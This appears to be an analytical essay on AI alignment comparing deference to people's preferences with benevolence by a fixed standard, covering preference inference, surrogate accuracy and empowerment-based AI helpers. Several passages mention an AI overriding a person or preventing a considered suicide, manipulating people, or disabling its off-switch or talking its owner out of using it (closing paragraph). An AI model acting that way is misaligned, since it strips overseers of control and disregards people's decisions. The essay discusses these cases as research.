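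Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, thought that the extra component was the hard part. He pointed out that an AI that knows about people will also have a clear concept of "not killing everyone", and that someone could just as well say that only a small component is missing to make the AI value that. Sotala replied that such a specific concept probably can't be described as briefly and naturally as simulating what others prefer. Byrnes then described finding the right concept inside a trained AI and attaching a strong positive value to it, a method that might install either disposition. He thought this would work equally well, or equally poorly, for "human flourishing" and for people's preferences. A second method, based on empathy, might work only for preferences, but he understood it less well.

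### Writing the procedure down

The example above assigned 5,000 bits to an unspecified procedure for reading off wants. Oesterheld (2015) tries to write down such a procedure in *Formalizing preference utilitarianism in physical world models*. The paper models the world as a cellular automaton, a collection of cells whose states change step by step according to fixed rules. Nothing in it is labelled as a person, so the formula has to identify both the agents and their wants from the pattern of cells.

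Any finite set of cells, together with their states, is a "structure". Let str@i be the event that a structure exists at time step i, and let u be a utility function, which gives a number to every possible history of the world. Oesterheld uses Bayes' theorem to find the probability that the structure's goal is to maximise u:

P(u | str@i) = P(str@i | u) · P(u) / P(str@i)

P(u) is how plausible the goal u is before anyone looks at the structure, and Oesterheld suggests making it lower for goals that take longer to describe. P(str@i | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximise u would put this structure there at that time. P(str@i) is the sum of P(str@i | u) · P(u) over all possible goals, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

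Suppose a thermostat's goal can only be a warm room, a cold room or nothing, with prior probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Someone who wanted a warm room would choose this thermostat with probability 0.08, someone who wanted a cold room with probability 0.001, and someone who did not care with probability 0.01. Multiplying each prior by the matching probability gives 0.016, 0.0002 and 0.006, which add up to 0.0222. The probability that the thermostat's goal is a warm room is therefore 0.016 / 0.0222, or about 72%.

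A structure's welfare in a history h is the average of u(h) over all goals, weighted by these probabilities. The benefactor maximises the total for every structure at every time:

Σ_i Σ_str@i Σ_u P(u | str@i) · u(h)

Oesterheld assumes that rocks and other meaningless structures drop out of this sum, because their most probable "goal" is a function that gives every history the same value.

The formula requires a complete history of the world, a prior over all possible goals, and an account of rational choice, which decision theorists still disagree about. Nobody could run it even in a small world. A 10-by-10 grid has 2^100 sets of cells, or about 10^30, and the benefactor would have to consider every possible goal for each set at each step. The prior that Oesterheld suggests is uncomputable, and real-world use would require full information about every particle. The total may also be infinite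 or depend on the order of summation. Oesterheld warns that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the result, and that this is hard to check because nobody can calculate the result.

Someone who benefits others by their own standard could simplify the formula by replacing u with a fixed standard v, which removes the need for Bayes' theorem. But the formula then no longer excludes rocks, so v needs a separate rule for which structures have a good at all. Oesterheld notes that life, sentience and personhood all seem very hard to define in physical terms. If deference is meant to cover every being with preferences, the procedure identifies both the beneficiaries and what they want, so P adds little or no complexity. Someone who wants to help one person, or only humans, still has to specify whom they mean.

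*Formal metaethics and metasemantics for AI alignment* introduces a procedure of this kind, which June Ku has written as a computer program. The program takes as input a complete causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it. For each brain, it looks for a decision algorithm that matches the brain's causal workings, summarises the person's behaviour briefly, and interprets the person charitably. It then works out what each person would value by their own standards for forming values, and combines the results.

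The only step Ku knew of that no computer could carry out was calculating Kolmogorov complexity, and Ku thought an approximation could replace it. The other steps might still take an unimaginably long time. According to *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, Ku's outline of the theory was about 4,800 words long. Frankena's list is far shorter, but it doesn't define any of its terms.

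Ku's requirement of charity suggests why the procedure might be long. Choosing the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour is not enough to reveal her wants, since *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) shows that an explanation with all her wants reversed is about equally simple. The procedure therefore needs another way to judge explanations. A commenter on *Select Agent Specifications as Natural Abstractions*, a follow-up to Sotala's essay, argued that the measure people use to judge models of humans is itself a complicated part of human preferences. If so, R contains some of the complexity that pointing was supposed to avoid.

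### The hidden clauses

A full statement of "give people what they want" would also have to specify several other things, including what counts as the agent. One reply to Christiano was that humans are too complicated for the phrase "weak agent" to pick out a single thing. The agent could be someone's urges at this moment, the goals she would write down after an hour's thought and a talk with friends, or everything her brain has learned to value, consciously or not. An AI that used the first definition might preserve everyone in a single frozen moment of bliss.

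A benefactor who uses his own standard can sometimes avoid this question. A doctor who cares only about a patient's blood pressure has to identify the patient's body but not the patient's true self. But a benefactor whose standard includes self-expression, as Frankena's list does, has to decide which self to help the person express.

Both benefactors have to decide who is included. One of Sotala's readers argued that "existing humans" are harder to specify than agents in general, so kindness to all agents would be simpler but might count insects equally with people. Carlsmith asks where to draw the line between babies, apples, thermostats and AIs. He tentatively suggests considering agency, cognitive sophistication and whether the being would have made a good partner for cooperation in other circumstances, but says this answer needs much more work. A benefactor who maximises pleasure must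 similarly decide which beings can feel it. Merely possible people are also a problem for both, since one benefactor could create people whose wants are easily satisfied and the other could create people who are easily pleased.

Some preferences also seem to deserve no help. Carlsmith mentions those of sadists and of an imaginary being that wants as many paperclips as possible. Benefiting people by one's own standard can face the same problem with sadists, because someone who maximises pleasure has to decide whether a torturer's pleasure counts.

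Other preferences are harmless but concern someone else's life. Carlsmith calls a preference "meddling" if it concerns what other people do with things that are properly their own. If Maria collects stamps and her neighbour wishes she would stop, a benefactor who defers to both of them has to decide whether the neighbour's wish counts. Excluding it requires a rule about what belongs to whom, and Carlsmith mentions taxation and parents' control over their children as problem cases. He thinks drawing such lines probably requires specific human values. A benefactor who acts on its own standard doesn't need this rule, because it doesn't take the neighbour's wishes as an input, but it may itself meddle with Maria's stamps.

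Greaves and Lederman describe a standard objection to the theory that a person's wellbeing consists in getting what she wants. Some of her preferences, such as those that lead her to give to charity, do not seem to be about her own wellbeing. A benefactor who defers to her preferences can simply help her give, but one who uses them as a standard of her good needs a further rule to exclude the donation.

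Deference needs another clause because the benefactor can change what people want. One of Sotala's readers described two ways to get this wrong. A benefactor who maximises how well people's preferences are satisfied at each moment has a reason to make those preferences easier to satisfy. One who always maximises the satisfaction of people's initial preferences will hold them to wishes they have outgrown. Sotala agreed and suggested that real kindness takes account of people's wish for their preferences to keep developing. Changing people's wants doesn't change the benefactor's own standard, so a benefactor who follows it has no such reason to change them, unless satisfying people's wants is part of the standard.

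A benefactor who defers to several people has to compare how strongly each of them wants things. Oesterheld points out that the utility functions u and 2u describe the same preferences equally well, but the second counts for twice as much in a sum. A benefactor with a single standard for everyone can measure everyone's good on its own scale.

| Clause | Deferential kindness | Own-standard benevolence |
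|---|---|---|
| Who is included | Needed | Needed |
| Which part of a person is the agent | Needed | Depends on the standard |
| What to do about sadism | Needed | Needed if the standard rewards pleasure or satisfaction |
| Which wishes about other people's lives count | Needed | Not needed |
| How to treat changes in people's wants | Needed | Depends on the standard |
| How to compare different people's wants | Needed | Comes with the standard |
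| What is good, and in what proportions | Not needed | Needed |

Deference has more clauses, but its length depends on how many bits each one takes. In the invented example, deference could grow by 16,060 bits before it was as long as the full account. A rule against sadism can't simply ignore every wish for someone else to be hurt, because people also want boxers to win, surgeons to operate and courts to punish criminals. The benefactor could instead point to people's own judgment, and ignore whatever wishes they would, on reflection, want ignored. That adds few bits, but in a society of committed sadists it would exclude nothing. A benefactor who still refused to help the sadists would have to write part of their own standard into the statement of deference.

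## How well can anyone tell what another person wants?

Even if a rule to respect other people's preferences is short to state, anyone who follows it has to work out what the other person wants. Usually the only evidence is what that person says and does, which always fits more than one set of wants.

A woman might tell her friends that she is on a diet but eat a slice of cake whenever a colleague brings one to the office. She may want cake and be getting what she wants. She may want to be healthy but give in when she sees cake. In principle, she may even want nothing and eat the cake by reflex.

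Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann make this problem exact in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function, R, which scores every action in every situation by how much the person wants it, and a planner, p, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and weakness of will. If π is what the person would do in every situation, then

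p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that an observer already knows π completely, and so could predict everything the dieter does. The observer still can't find R, because every possible R can be paired with a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour anyway. The task is like being told that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to say what the first one is.

Asking the dieter does not solve the problem, because her answers are part of π too. If she says she regrets the cake, an observer can take this as a sincere report or as one more thing she wanted to do.

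### Simple but absurd explanations

Three of the simplest explanations that fit the evidence are absurd, so we can't just choose the simplest, as scientists often do. The table applies these three to the dieter and adds the explanation most people would give.

| Explanation | What she wants | How she chooses | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is perfectly rational | Exactly what she does at each moment | Picks what she wants most | Letting her carry on |
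| She is perfectly irrational | The opposite of what she does | Picks what she wants least | Stopping whatever she chooses |
| She wants nothing | Nothing | Reacts automatically | Nothing |
| She is a weak-willed dieter | Health, and a little cake | Plans sensibly until she sees cake | Keeping cake out of sight |

Any explanation of her behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce it. The three absurd explanations contain little else. For example, "She wants whatever she does" adds only a line or so to a description of what she does. The fourth explanation also has to specify how much of her cake-eating is weakness and how much is enjoyment. Her behaviour would be the same whether she eats a third more cake than she really wants or twice as much.

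In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann mention, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. To say what those people really wanted, an observer would have to estimate what they would have paid for each product without the influence. A sensible account of a real person would need many such estimates.

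The proof that the absurd explanations are among the shortest assumes a reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer. They point out that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and that people sometimes change their minds about what is rational after hearing an argument. But even if the conjecture were false, an observer could not use simplicity to tell whether the dieter wants health or illness, because the explanation with all her wants reversed is about as short as the sensible one.

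Looking inside someone's head would help only an observer who could interpret what was there. In another example from the paper, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and calculate from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. An observer could tell which she wanted if her reasoning were readable as a computer program, with a step labelled "estimate from cards", but brains have no such labels.

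### Reading people by instinct

Most people would still agree about the dieter. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that humans must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that they cannot have learned those assumptions from observation alone.

In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong suggests that evolution supplied the assumptions. People model others with the same mental machinery they use to understand themselves. This lets them easily see the dieter as someone who wants good things and pursues them imperfectly, an explanation that predicts her behaviour quite well. But the explanation is simple only for a mind that already has the machinery. Armstrong compares it to the idea that thunder means Thor is angry, which comes easily to humans but is far more complicated than electromagnetism when written out in full.

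A non-human intelligence could therefore predict and manipulate people perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational. It would then give the dieter more cake. Armstrong says the intelligence would not be wrong, because a preference is an interpretation of a person and not a fact about the world.

A reader called Veedrac disagreed, arguing that it would be a factual mistake to deny that he prefers a happy life to one of agony. Some things are hotter than others whether a temperature scale runs up or down, and Veedrac thought that an observer who fully understood minds would likewise see that people like some things more than others. Armstrong replied that a generic outside observer would not find any particular set of preferences in us. He thought humans could manage with their shared interpretation, but that an AI would need to be given it. Without it, the AI could predict people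 but would not separate their wants from their mistakes as humans do.

On both Veedrac's and Armstrong's views, an observer can't tell what people want just by watching what they do. For Veedrac the observer also has to understand feelings, and for Armstrong it also needs human assumptions. An AI that learns from human writing may pick up some of those assumptions, since novels and advice columns are full of people interpreting one another.

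### Relatives who guess a patient's wishes

Studies of how well people predict each other's preferences avoid this difficulty by treating what a person says they want as the right answer. The largest body of evidence concerns surrogates, who decide for patients who cannot decide for themselves and are usually supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen.

In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies in which patients said whether they would want various treatments in hypothetical situations, and their surrogates separately guessed the answers. In one scenario, the patient has been in a coma for months after a stroke, is unlikely to wake up, and needs a machine to breathe. The question is whether doctors should try to revive the patient if the heart stops. Across 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates,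 the surrogates were right 68% of the time.

A coin toss would answer a yes-or-no question correctly half the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients predicted their wishes no better than relatives appointed by default under the law, and surrogates who had discussed the patient's wishes did no better than those who had not. Some later research suggests that such discussions only make surrogates less likely to say that they don't know.

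A rule that uses no personal knowledge of the patient predicted treatment preferences about as well as surrogates did. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, based the rule on surveys of the American public. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and that they don't want it otherwise. In the scenarios where a comparison was possible, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. Both figures are above the surrogates' overall accuracy of 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier than the rest. The rule and the surrogates may have been right about different patients, so a surrogate who knew the rule might have been more accurate than either.

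Recent evidence from couples is similar. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) studied 667 Swiss adults aged 50 or over. More than 80% felt that they knew their partner's end-of-life wishes rather well or very well. When they rated how important 11 things, such as not dying alone, were to their partner, they matched the partner's answer exactly on an average of 5.1. They got an average of 8.6 right on the easier task of judging whether each thing was important or unimportant to the partner.

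On three questions about medical treatment, the partners averaged 1.9 right answers. About 63% of the sample wanted doctors to try to revive them if their heart stopped, 95% wanted to forgo life-prolonging treatment if they were unlikely to regain their faculties, and 59% would accept reduced awareness to relieve unbearable symptoms. A stranger who gave the majority answer to all three would have averaged about 0.63 + 0.95 + 0.59 = 2.17. The comparison is a little unfair to the partners, who could answer "don't know" and did not have the survey results.

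### Where the guesses go wrong

Many surrogates replace the patient's wishes with their own. Marks and Arkes (2008), in *Patient and Surrogate Disagreement in End-of-Life Decisions*, looked at surrogates who had wrongly guessed what a seriously ill patient wanted. On whether the patient would want resuscitation, 62.5% of the 144 wrong guesses matched what the surrogate wanted for the patient. On whether the patient would rather extend life or relieve pain, 88.4% of the 294 wrong guesses did. Each question had two possible answers, so around half might have matched by chance. The bias is therefore modest for resuscitation and very strong for the choice between extending life and relieving pain.

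These surrogates were trying to report what the patient wanted, but many reported what they thought the patient should have, and so applied their own standard. Shaw's man with the chocolate ice cream makes a different mistake, giving others what he would like for himself. People make that mistake about treatment too. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, found that 153 people in romantic relationships tended to predict that their partner would make the same choices they would.

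Predicting a partner's wishes from one's own makes some sense, because couples often agree, but it can be less accurate than going by what most people want. Suppose 63% of people want resuscitation and someone guesses a stranger's wishes from his own. He is right when both want it or neither does, which is about 53% of the time (0.63² + 0.37²). If he instead guessed that every stranger wanted resuscitation, he would be right 63% of the time.

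Patients also change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. Even a surrogate who knew exactly what a patient wanted last year would sometimes be wrong about what the patient wants now.

### Predicting preferences by computer

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a "patient preference predictor", which would use a large survey to estimate a patient's wishes from characteristics such as age, education and religion (*From inferring preferences to enabling choice*). *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) tested the idea with data on 1,811 people from the Swiss part of a European survey on ageing, which Meier and colleagues also used. One model used only demographic data, another used information that hospitals are likely to have, and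 a third added details of the person's own preferences. All three were better than people's partners at predicting whether they would want resuscitation, and the best was right 70.6% of the time. That is a useful improvement, but it is only about seven percentage points more accurate than always guessing "yes" would have been in Meier and colleagues' sample.

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed training a language model on material from an individual patient to predict that patient's preferences about care. Nobody seems to have tested a full version on real incapacitated patients, but researchers have tested whether language models can learn a person's preferences from a few of their choices.

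In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues used the answers of real people with a history of cancer to simulate 50 patients, then tested how well GPT-4 could predict the simulated patients' choices. Each choice was between two treatments that differed in expected survival, side effects and cost. Given 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted 20 others with about 70% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 64% with ten examples and to 53%, hardly better than chance, with five.

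In a later study of kidney transplants, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, the same team made the simulated patients differ more from one another. GPT-4 predicted one choice for each of 605 patients. It was right 75.5% of the time after seeing one earlier choice and 80% after seeing five. Much of that accuracy must come from knowing what most patients prefer, since one choice reveals little about a person. Simulated patients may also be easier to predict than real ones, because they follow a formula and never change their minds.

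*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that giving language models 20 examples of how a person would allocate kidneys between patients hardly improved their predictions of that person's other decisions. A small neural network trained on the same examples was right 82% of the time when people had to choose, and 76% when they could remain undecided, so the examples contained useful information that the language models didn't use. Newer models may do better, since GPT-4, one of the models tested, dates from 2023.

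Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a personalised predictor has no useful role. If a patient once wrote in an email that she never wanted to live on a ventilator, her doctors can read the email. If she left no such evidence, the predictor can only rely on what similar people want, while its answer appears to be specific to her. Many cases will lie between these extremes, though. A patient may have left hundreds of remarks about pain, independence and religion that together make one answer more likely, even if no single remark settles the question. In the cancer study, GPT-4's accuracy rose as it was shown more choices, which suggests that weak evidence can add up. But those choices were all about treatment, while most old emails are about other things.

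### The value lost in gifts

Gifts are another measure of how well people know each other's wants. Waldfogel reasoned in *The Deadweight Loss of Christmas* (1993) that someone who receives $50 in cash can buy whatever she likes best, so a giver who spends $50 on a present can usually at best match her choice. If she values the present at only $40, the giver has wasted $10.

Waldfogel asked 86 economics students at Yale what their Christmas presents had cost and how much they would have been willing to pay for them, leaving out sentimental value. On average they thought the givers had spent $438, but they would have paid only $313. In another survey, 58 students said how much cash they would accept instead of each present, which usually gives a higher figure than asking what people would pay. They valued presents costing $509 at $462. Waldfogel concluded that between a tenth and a third of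 the value of presents was lost.

The loss depended on who gave the present. The table shows results from the second survey.

| Giver | Presents other than cash | Value as a share of price | Share of all gifts that were cash or gift certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 31 | 98.8% | 6.1% |
| Partner | 8 | 91.7% | 0% |
| Parent | 113 | 86.5% | 9.6% |
| Sibling | 49 | 86.2% | 5.8% |
| Aunt or uncle | 24 | 64.4% | 14.3% |
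| Grandparent | 15 | 62.9% | 42.3% |

Some of these groups are small, but close friends and family clearly chose better than more distant relatives. Grandparents chose worst and were also the most likely to give cash, so perhaps many of them knew they were poor judges of what the recipient wanted. The Swiss couples were more confident than their accuracy justified. People can learn more from giving presents, since a giver may see a jumper go unworn, whereas hardly anyone finds out whether they guessed a dying relative's wishes correctly.

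Economists dispute these estimates, and Bruegel's *The microeconomics of Christmas* (2018) reviews the controversy. They disagree about whether gifts lose value at all and whether to leave out sentimental value. If a student treasures an ugly scarf because her grandmother knitted it, the present was not a waste, but her affection for it doesn't show that her grandmother knew her taste. Leaving out sentimental value therefore makes sense when the aim is to measure how well givers know recipients' tastes. The students also had to guess what their presents cost, and if they guessed too high, the losses were smaller than they appeared.

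A present can also be worth more to the recipient than the cash it cost. Waldfogel allows that someone may know the recipient "better than she knows herself" and find her a present she would never have thought of buying. Recipients valued friends' presents at nearly 99% of their cost on average, but the values varied so widely that some presents must have been worth much more to the recipient than they cost.

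### Knowing what is good for someone

Someone who benefits others by their own standard can avoid part of this problem. A doctor whose only aim is to lower the dieter's blood pressure needs to know what it is, how cake affects it and whether she would stick to a diet. Armstrong and Mindermann's result doesn't make these questions about her body and behaviour any harder. The doctor doesn't have to decide whether she wants cake or merely gives in to it, unless the doctor's standard includes whether she gets what she wants.

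In medicine, a plausible standard of benefit usually includes what the patient cares about. An operation might give a patient another year of life but leave him unable to speak. Whether that would be good for him depends on how much he cares about talking to his family, and two patients with the same illness may differ. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* points out that often no treatment is medically superior, and the choice depends on how the patient would weigh the risks and benefits. Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, therefore propose using preference predictors to help doctors who are deciding what would be best for a patient, as well as those trying to follow the patient's wishes.

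A general idea of good treatment may still be somewhat easier to apply than one patient's values. In *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations*, three experts rated a language model's advice on 50 simulated cases. They gave it 3.92 out of 5 for being medically reasonable and 3.58 for reflecting the patient's values, although the model had those values in writing. But "medically reasonable" is a low standard that several treatments can meet even when only one is best for the patient.

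A benefactor who uses a cruder standard, such as the number of months a patient survives, doesn't need to know as much but runs a greater risk of doing something that isn't good for the patient.

Mistakes about a person's good are also harder to detect than mistakes about their preferences. Researchers could calculate the 68% accuracy figure by comparing surrogates' guesses with patients' own answers. They would first have to agree on what is good for people before they could measure how often benefactors are right about it.

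## Can a benefactor defer without knowing what the other person wants?

Someone who clears the snow from an old man's path doesn't need to know whether he is going to church or to the pub. Much everyday help is like this, so deference may be easy even though people often misjudge one another's wishes. A benefactor can ask people what they want, follow their instructions, or keep their options open and let them choose.

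A benefactor can defer without knowing what the other person wants by asking and then obeying, as a waiter does. But babies and unconscious patients can't answer, and constant questions are a nuisance. Asking also fails people like the lonely man, who agreed to each of his fifty doses. A benefactor can instead keep someone's options open without any conversation, and AI researchers have a formula for this.

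### Empowerment in a small grid

Empowerment is a measure of how many different outcomes an agent can bring about by its own actions. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, define the empowerment of someone in situation s as

E(s) = max I(A ; S | s), where I(A ; S | s) = H(S | s) − H(S | A, s)

Here A is a sequence of actions of fixed length, S is the situation it leads to, and H is uncertainty, measured in bits. The difference, I, is how much learning the person's actions reduces an observer's uncertainty about the outcome. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose among the available actions, whatever they actually do. If each action has only one possible result, E(s) is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different situations the person can reach.

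Imagine a floor two squares deep and four squares wide, with a wall down the middle. A door in the wall joins two squares, and a woman stands on the square just left of the door. On each turn she can stay still or step to a neighbouring square. A helper decides whether the door is open.

| Moves | Squares she can reach, door shut | Empowerment | Squares she can reach, door open | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
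| 1 | 3 | 1.58 bits | 4 | 2.00 bits |
| 2 | 4 | 2.00 bits | 7 | 2.81 bits |
| 3 | 4 | 2.00 bits | 8 | 3.00 bits |

If she has three moves, opening the door doubles the number of squares she can reach, which adds one bit to her empowerment. The helper doesn't need to know which square she prefers. A helper with its own idea of what is good for her might instead carry her to the sunniest square whatever she did. Only one outcome would then be possible, so her empowerment would be log₂ 1, or zero.

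Opening more doors does not always increase a person's empowerment. In an example from Du and colleagues, a robot controls four doors, but one is too small for the person and two others lead to the same place. Opening one of those two and the remaining door gives the person as much empowerment as opening all four.

### Helpers that do not guess

Du and colleagues compared this approach with guessing what the person wants. They simulated a person trapped by heavy blocks on a grid, and a helper that could move the blocks. Some helpers tried to infer the person's destination from how the person moved, while another tried only to increase the person's empowerment. The table gives the results of 100 trials with the person trapped in the centre.

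| Helper's method | Person reached the destination | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the destination | 100% | 1.9 |
| Infers it from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers it from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.3 |
| Raises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The guessing helpers failed when they mistakenly put a block on the person's destination. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the helper no further clues, and neither moved again. The empowering helper never got stuck like this, but it was slower because it cleared routes the person did not need. Du and colleagues conclude that guessing is better when the helper has a short and correct list of possible goals.

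They also tested 20 people on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags. An AI copilot that couldn't see the flags could override the player's controls. Players landed successfully 33% of the time when the copilot's training included a bonus for a rough measure of empowerment, and 17% of the time without it. But when the researchers gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot tended to override the player and hover. A craft in the air can still go to many places, whereas one that has landed cannot, so hovering kept the player's options open but stopped the player from landing.

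A similar failure occurred in experiments by Franzmeyer and colleagues (2022), which Jacob Cannell (2022) describes in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. Their helper tried to maximise the number of states that another agent, the leader, could reach. It learned to open a door for the leader. If it planned far enough ahead, it also learned to stop blocking a tunnel that led to a large reward. A helper that planned less far ahead blocked the tunnel because the leader would have fewer options inside it. That helper acted paternalistically, although its only aim was to increase the leader's choices. In a game of tag, helpers that maximised the leader's choices protected it from pursuers better than helpers trained directly to do so.

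*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) changes the measure to "effective empowerment", which drops the maximum from the formula and uses the person's actual behaviour. If the woman on the grid never enters the right-hand room and ends up equally often on each square of the left-hand one, her effective empowerment is two bits whether the door is open or shut, so the helper gets no credit for options she ignores. But if she always takes the same steps to the same square, her effective empowerment is zero, however much she likes it there.

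Myers and colleagues prove that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment sets a minimum for how well people do on average by their own goals:

√E ≤ (β / e) · J

J is the average reward people achieve, β is how reliably they choose the option they prefer, and e is about 2.718. The proof assumes that people's goals are spread evenly over all possible states of the world. Real goals are not spread evenly; for example, far more people want to sit in the garden than in a cupboard.

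Myers and colleagues' method worked with up to ten blocks on the grid, where Du and colleagues' method did worse than a helper that moved at random. They also tested it in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated partner that imitated human players. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 with this method, compared with 69 with a random helper, 39 with a helper that inferred its partner's goals and 5 with Du and colleagues' method. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the helper learned to wait until its partner had put an onion in a pot, then add another to the same pot, even though a different pot was nearly full. It followed its partner's lead without any representation of what the partner wanted. Myers and colleagues did not test the method with real people.

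### Writing only the obvious part

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that help programmers. These assistants often write a long block of code that starts well and then solves the wrong problem. Asking programmers what the code is for would interrupt their work.

Ellis and colleagues took existing programs, cut each off at a random point, and had a language model estimate how likely the next stretch of code was. They then trained the assistant to write the longest stretch whose probability stayed above a threshold, and then stop. Writing predictable code gives the programmer little control over the final program, because almost anyone would write the same thing. The assistant writes that part and leaves the next real decision to the programmer.

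Eighteen people tried both this assistant and an untrained one that could write at most 20 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time. Fourteen preferred this assistant. It made fewer suggestions per person (about 208, compared with 333), but people accepted a larger share of them (8.1%, compared with 6.2%). They also later deleted less of the text they accepted, an average of 9.6 characters per suggestion compared with 12.9. In a separate test, a simulated programmer solved 17.6% of 554 competition problems with one version of the assistant, and at most 7% with the same model trained differently or not at all.

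Participants may have liked shorter suggestions, since the new assistant's were about half as long. Ellis and colleagues tested only competition problems, which are tidier than most programming. The assistant also knows a good deal about people, because it has to predict what programmers usually write, though it doesn't need to know what the particular programmer it is helping is trying to make.

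### Helping one person at another's expense

A helper that increases one person's options can reduce someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of an AI that keeps a manager's calendar flexible by booking scarce meeting rooms, which leaves the rest of the team with nowhere to meet. They measure the harm to a bystander as

D = J(reference assistant) − J(actual assistant)

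where J is the bystander's effective empowerment added up over time, with later moments counting for less. The reference assistant might, for example, act at random. If D is positive, the assistant has disempowered the bystander.

The experiments used computer-generated grids where an assistant moved boxes for one person while a bystander went about their own business. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 27% to 96% of the grids, depending on the conditions. On the same grids, the rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective, and more capable assistants did not always do more harm. The definition of disempowerment counts any loss of power, however small, so these figures measure how often bystanders lost power but not how much they lost. The simulated people also never changed their behaviour in response to the assistant, whereas a real team would soon complain about the meeting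 rooms.

An assistant could count everyone's options, but it would need a rule for weighing one person's options against another's. Moving a box from one doorway to another might give one person more options and another person fewer, leaving the total unchanged. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes a measure based on the goals people might have, without assuming that the AI can find out which goals they do have. Its analysis of some simplified situations suggests that an AI with this objective would follow orders, avoid irreversible changes and share resources fairly. The AI would still need a model of how people would behave if they had each goal.

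### Is empowerment almost enough?

Cannell's essay makes the boldest claim for empowerment, that a safe AI does not need a detailed model of human values and "simply needs to empower us". Money, health, knowledge and influence help with almost any long-term aim, so a benefactor who makes people more capable will do roughly what they would want, whatever their aims are.

In the comments, Cannell put this more exactly. Let V be how much a person values the state of the world at time t, and P how much empowerment the person has in that state. Let β, a number below 1, be the weight given to each period relative to the one before. Cannell claims that as β approaches 1, meaning that the person cares a great deal about the distant future, the plan that maximises Σ β^t · P becomes nearly the same as the plan that maximises Σ β^t · V. At β = 0.5, a benefit ten periods away counts for about a thousandth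 of its value, and at β = 0.99 it counts for about 90%.

If Cannell is right, a kind AI takes very little more description than a selfish one. It would use the same understanding of the world to pursue other people's empowerment instead of its own.

Readers objected that people often want to use up their options. A couple who have a child can take fewer holidays, and Myers and colleagues warn that an assistant should not discourage them from having one for that reason. One commenter mentioned tourists who board a submarine and protesters who volunteer to be tied to a tree. Others pointed out that an empowering AI would have people save money and never spend it. Cannell agreed that empowerment covers only the long-term part of what people want, hence the "almost" in his title. He suggested that the AI learn people's short-term values, which he thinks are easier to learn, but it would then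 need some of the knowledge that empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

The commenter JenniferRM asked what the AI would do if a person decided to die after 500 years of climbing mountains and proving theorems. Cannell replied that an AI devoted only to that person's empowerment would never want them to give up. He later argued that even an ideally kind AI would prevent suicide, because most possible versions of the person would prefer to live. Another reader answered that several countries allow euthanasia. An AI that overrules a person's considered decision is not deferring to that person, even if it is right to intervene.

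Another objection was that a person can have control over outcomes without being able to get what they want. A commenter imagined a person in front of a box that scrambles their every action and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. That person has enormous empowerment but no idea what any action will do. Similarly, the woman on the grid would still have three bits of empowerment if a helper rewired her controls so that she could still reach each square, but by an unpredictable route.

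It is also unclear what empowerment means for some weak agents. One reader could not say how to spend a trillion dollars on empowering a pet turtle. It seems easier to give the turtle what it wants, which is probably lettuce and a warm rock.

### Counsel and manipulation

An empowering AI might also change what people want. Cannell allows that it might use "clever words" to steer people towards greater power in the future. A critic thought it would persuade or rewrite everyone into wanting power above all else, so that very different people would end up alike. Cannell replied that the AI would have no reason to change people's long-term goals, though it might want to make them more patient.

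Byrnes (2026) argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that this problem also affects asking and obeying. An AI can obey every order and still influence which orders it gets. If its owner wants to switch it off, the AI can disable the switch or talk the owner out of using it. People would call the second method manipulation if they disliked it and counsel if they approved. A benefactor who defers therefore needs to know the difference between manipulation and counsel.

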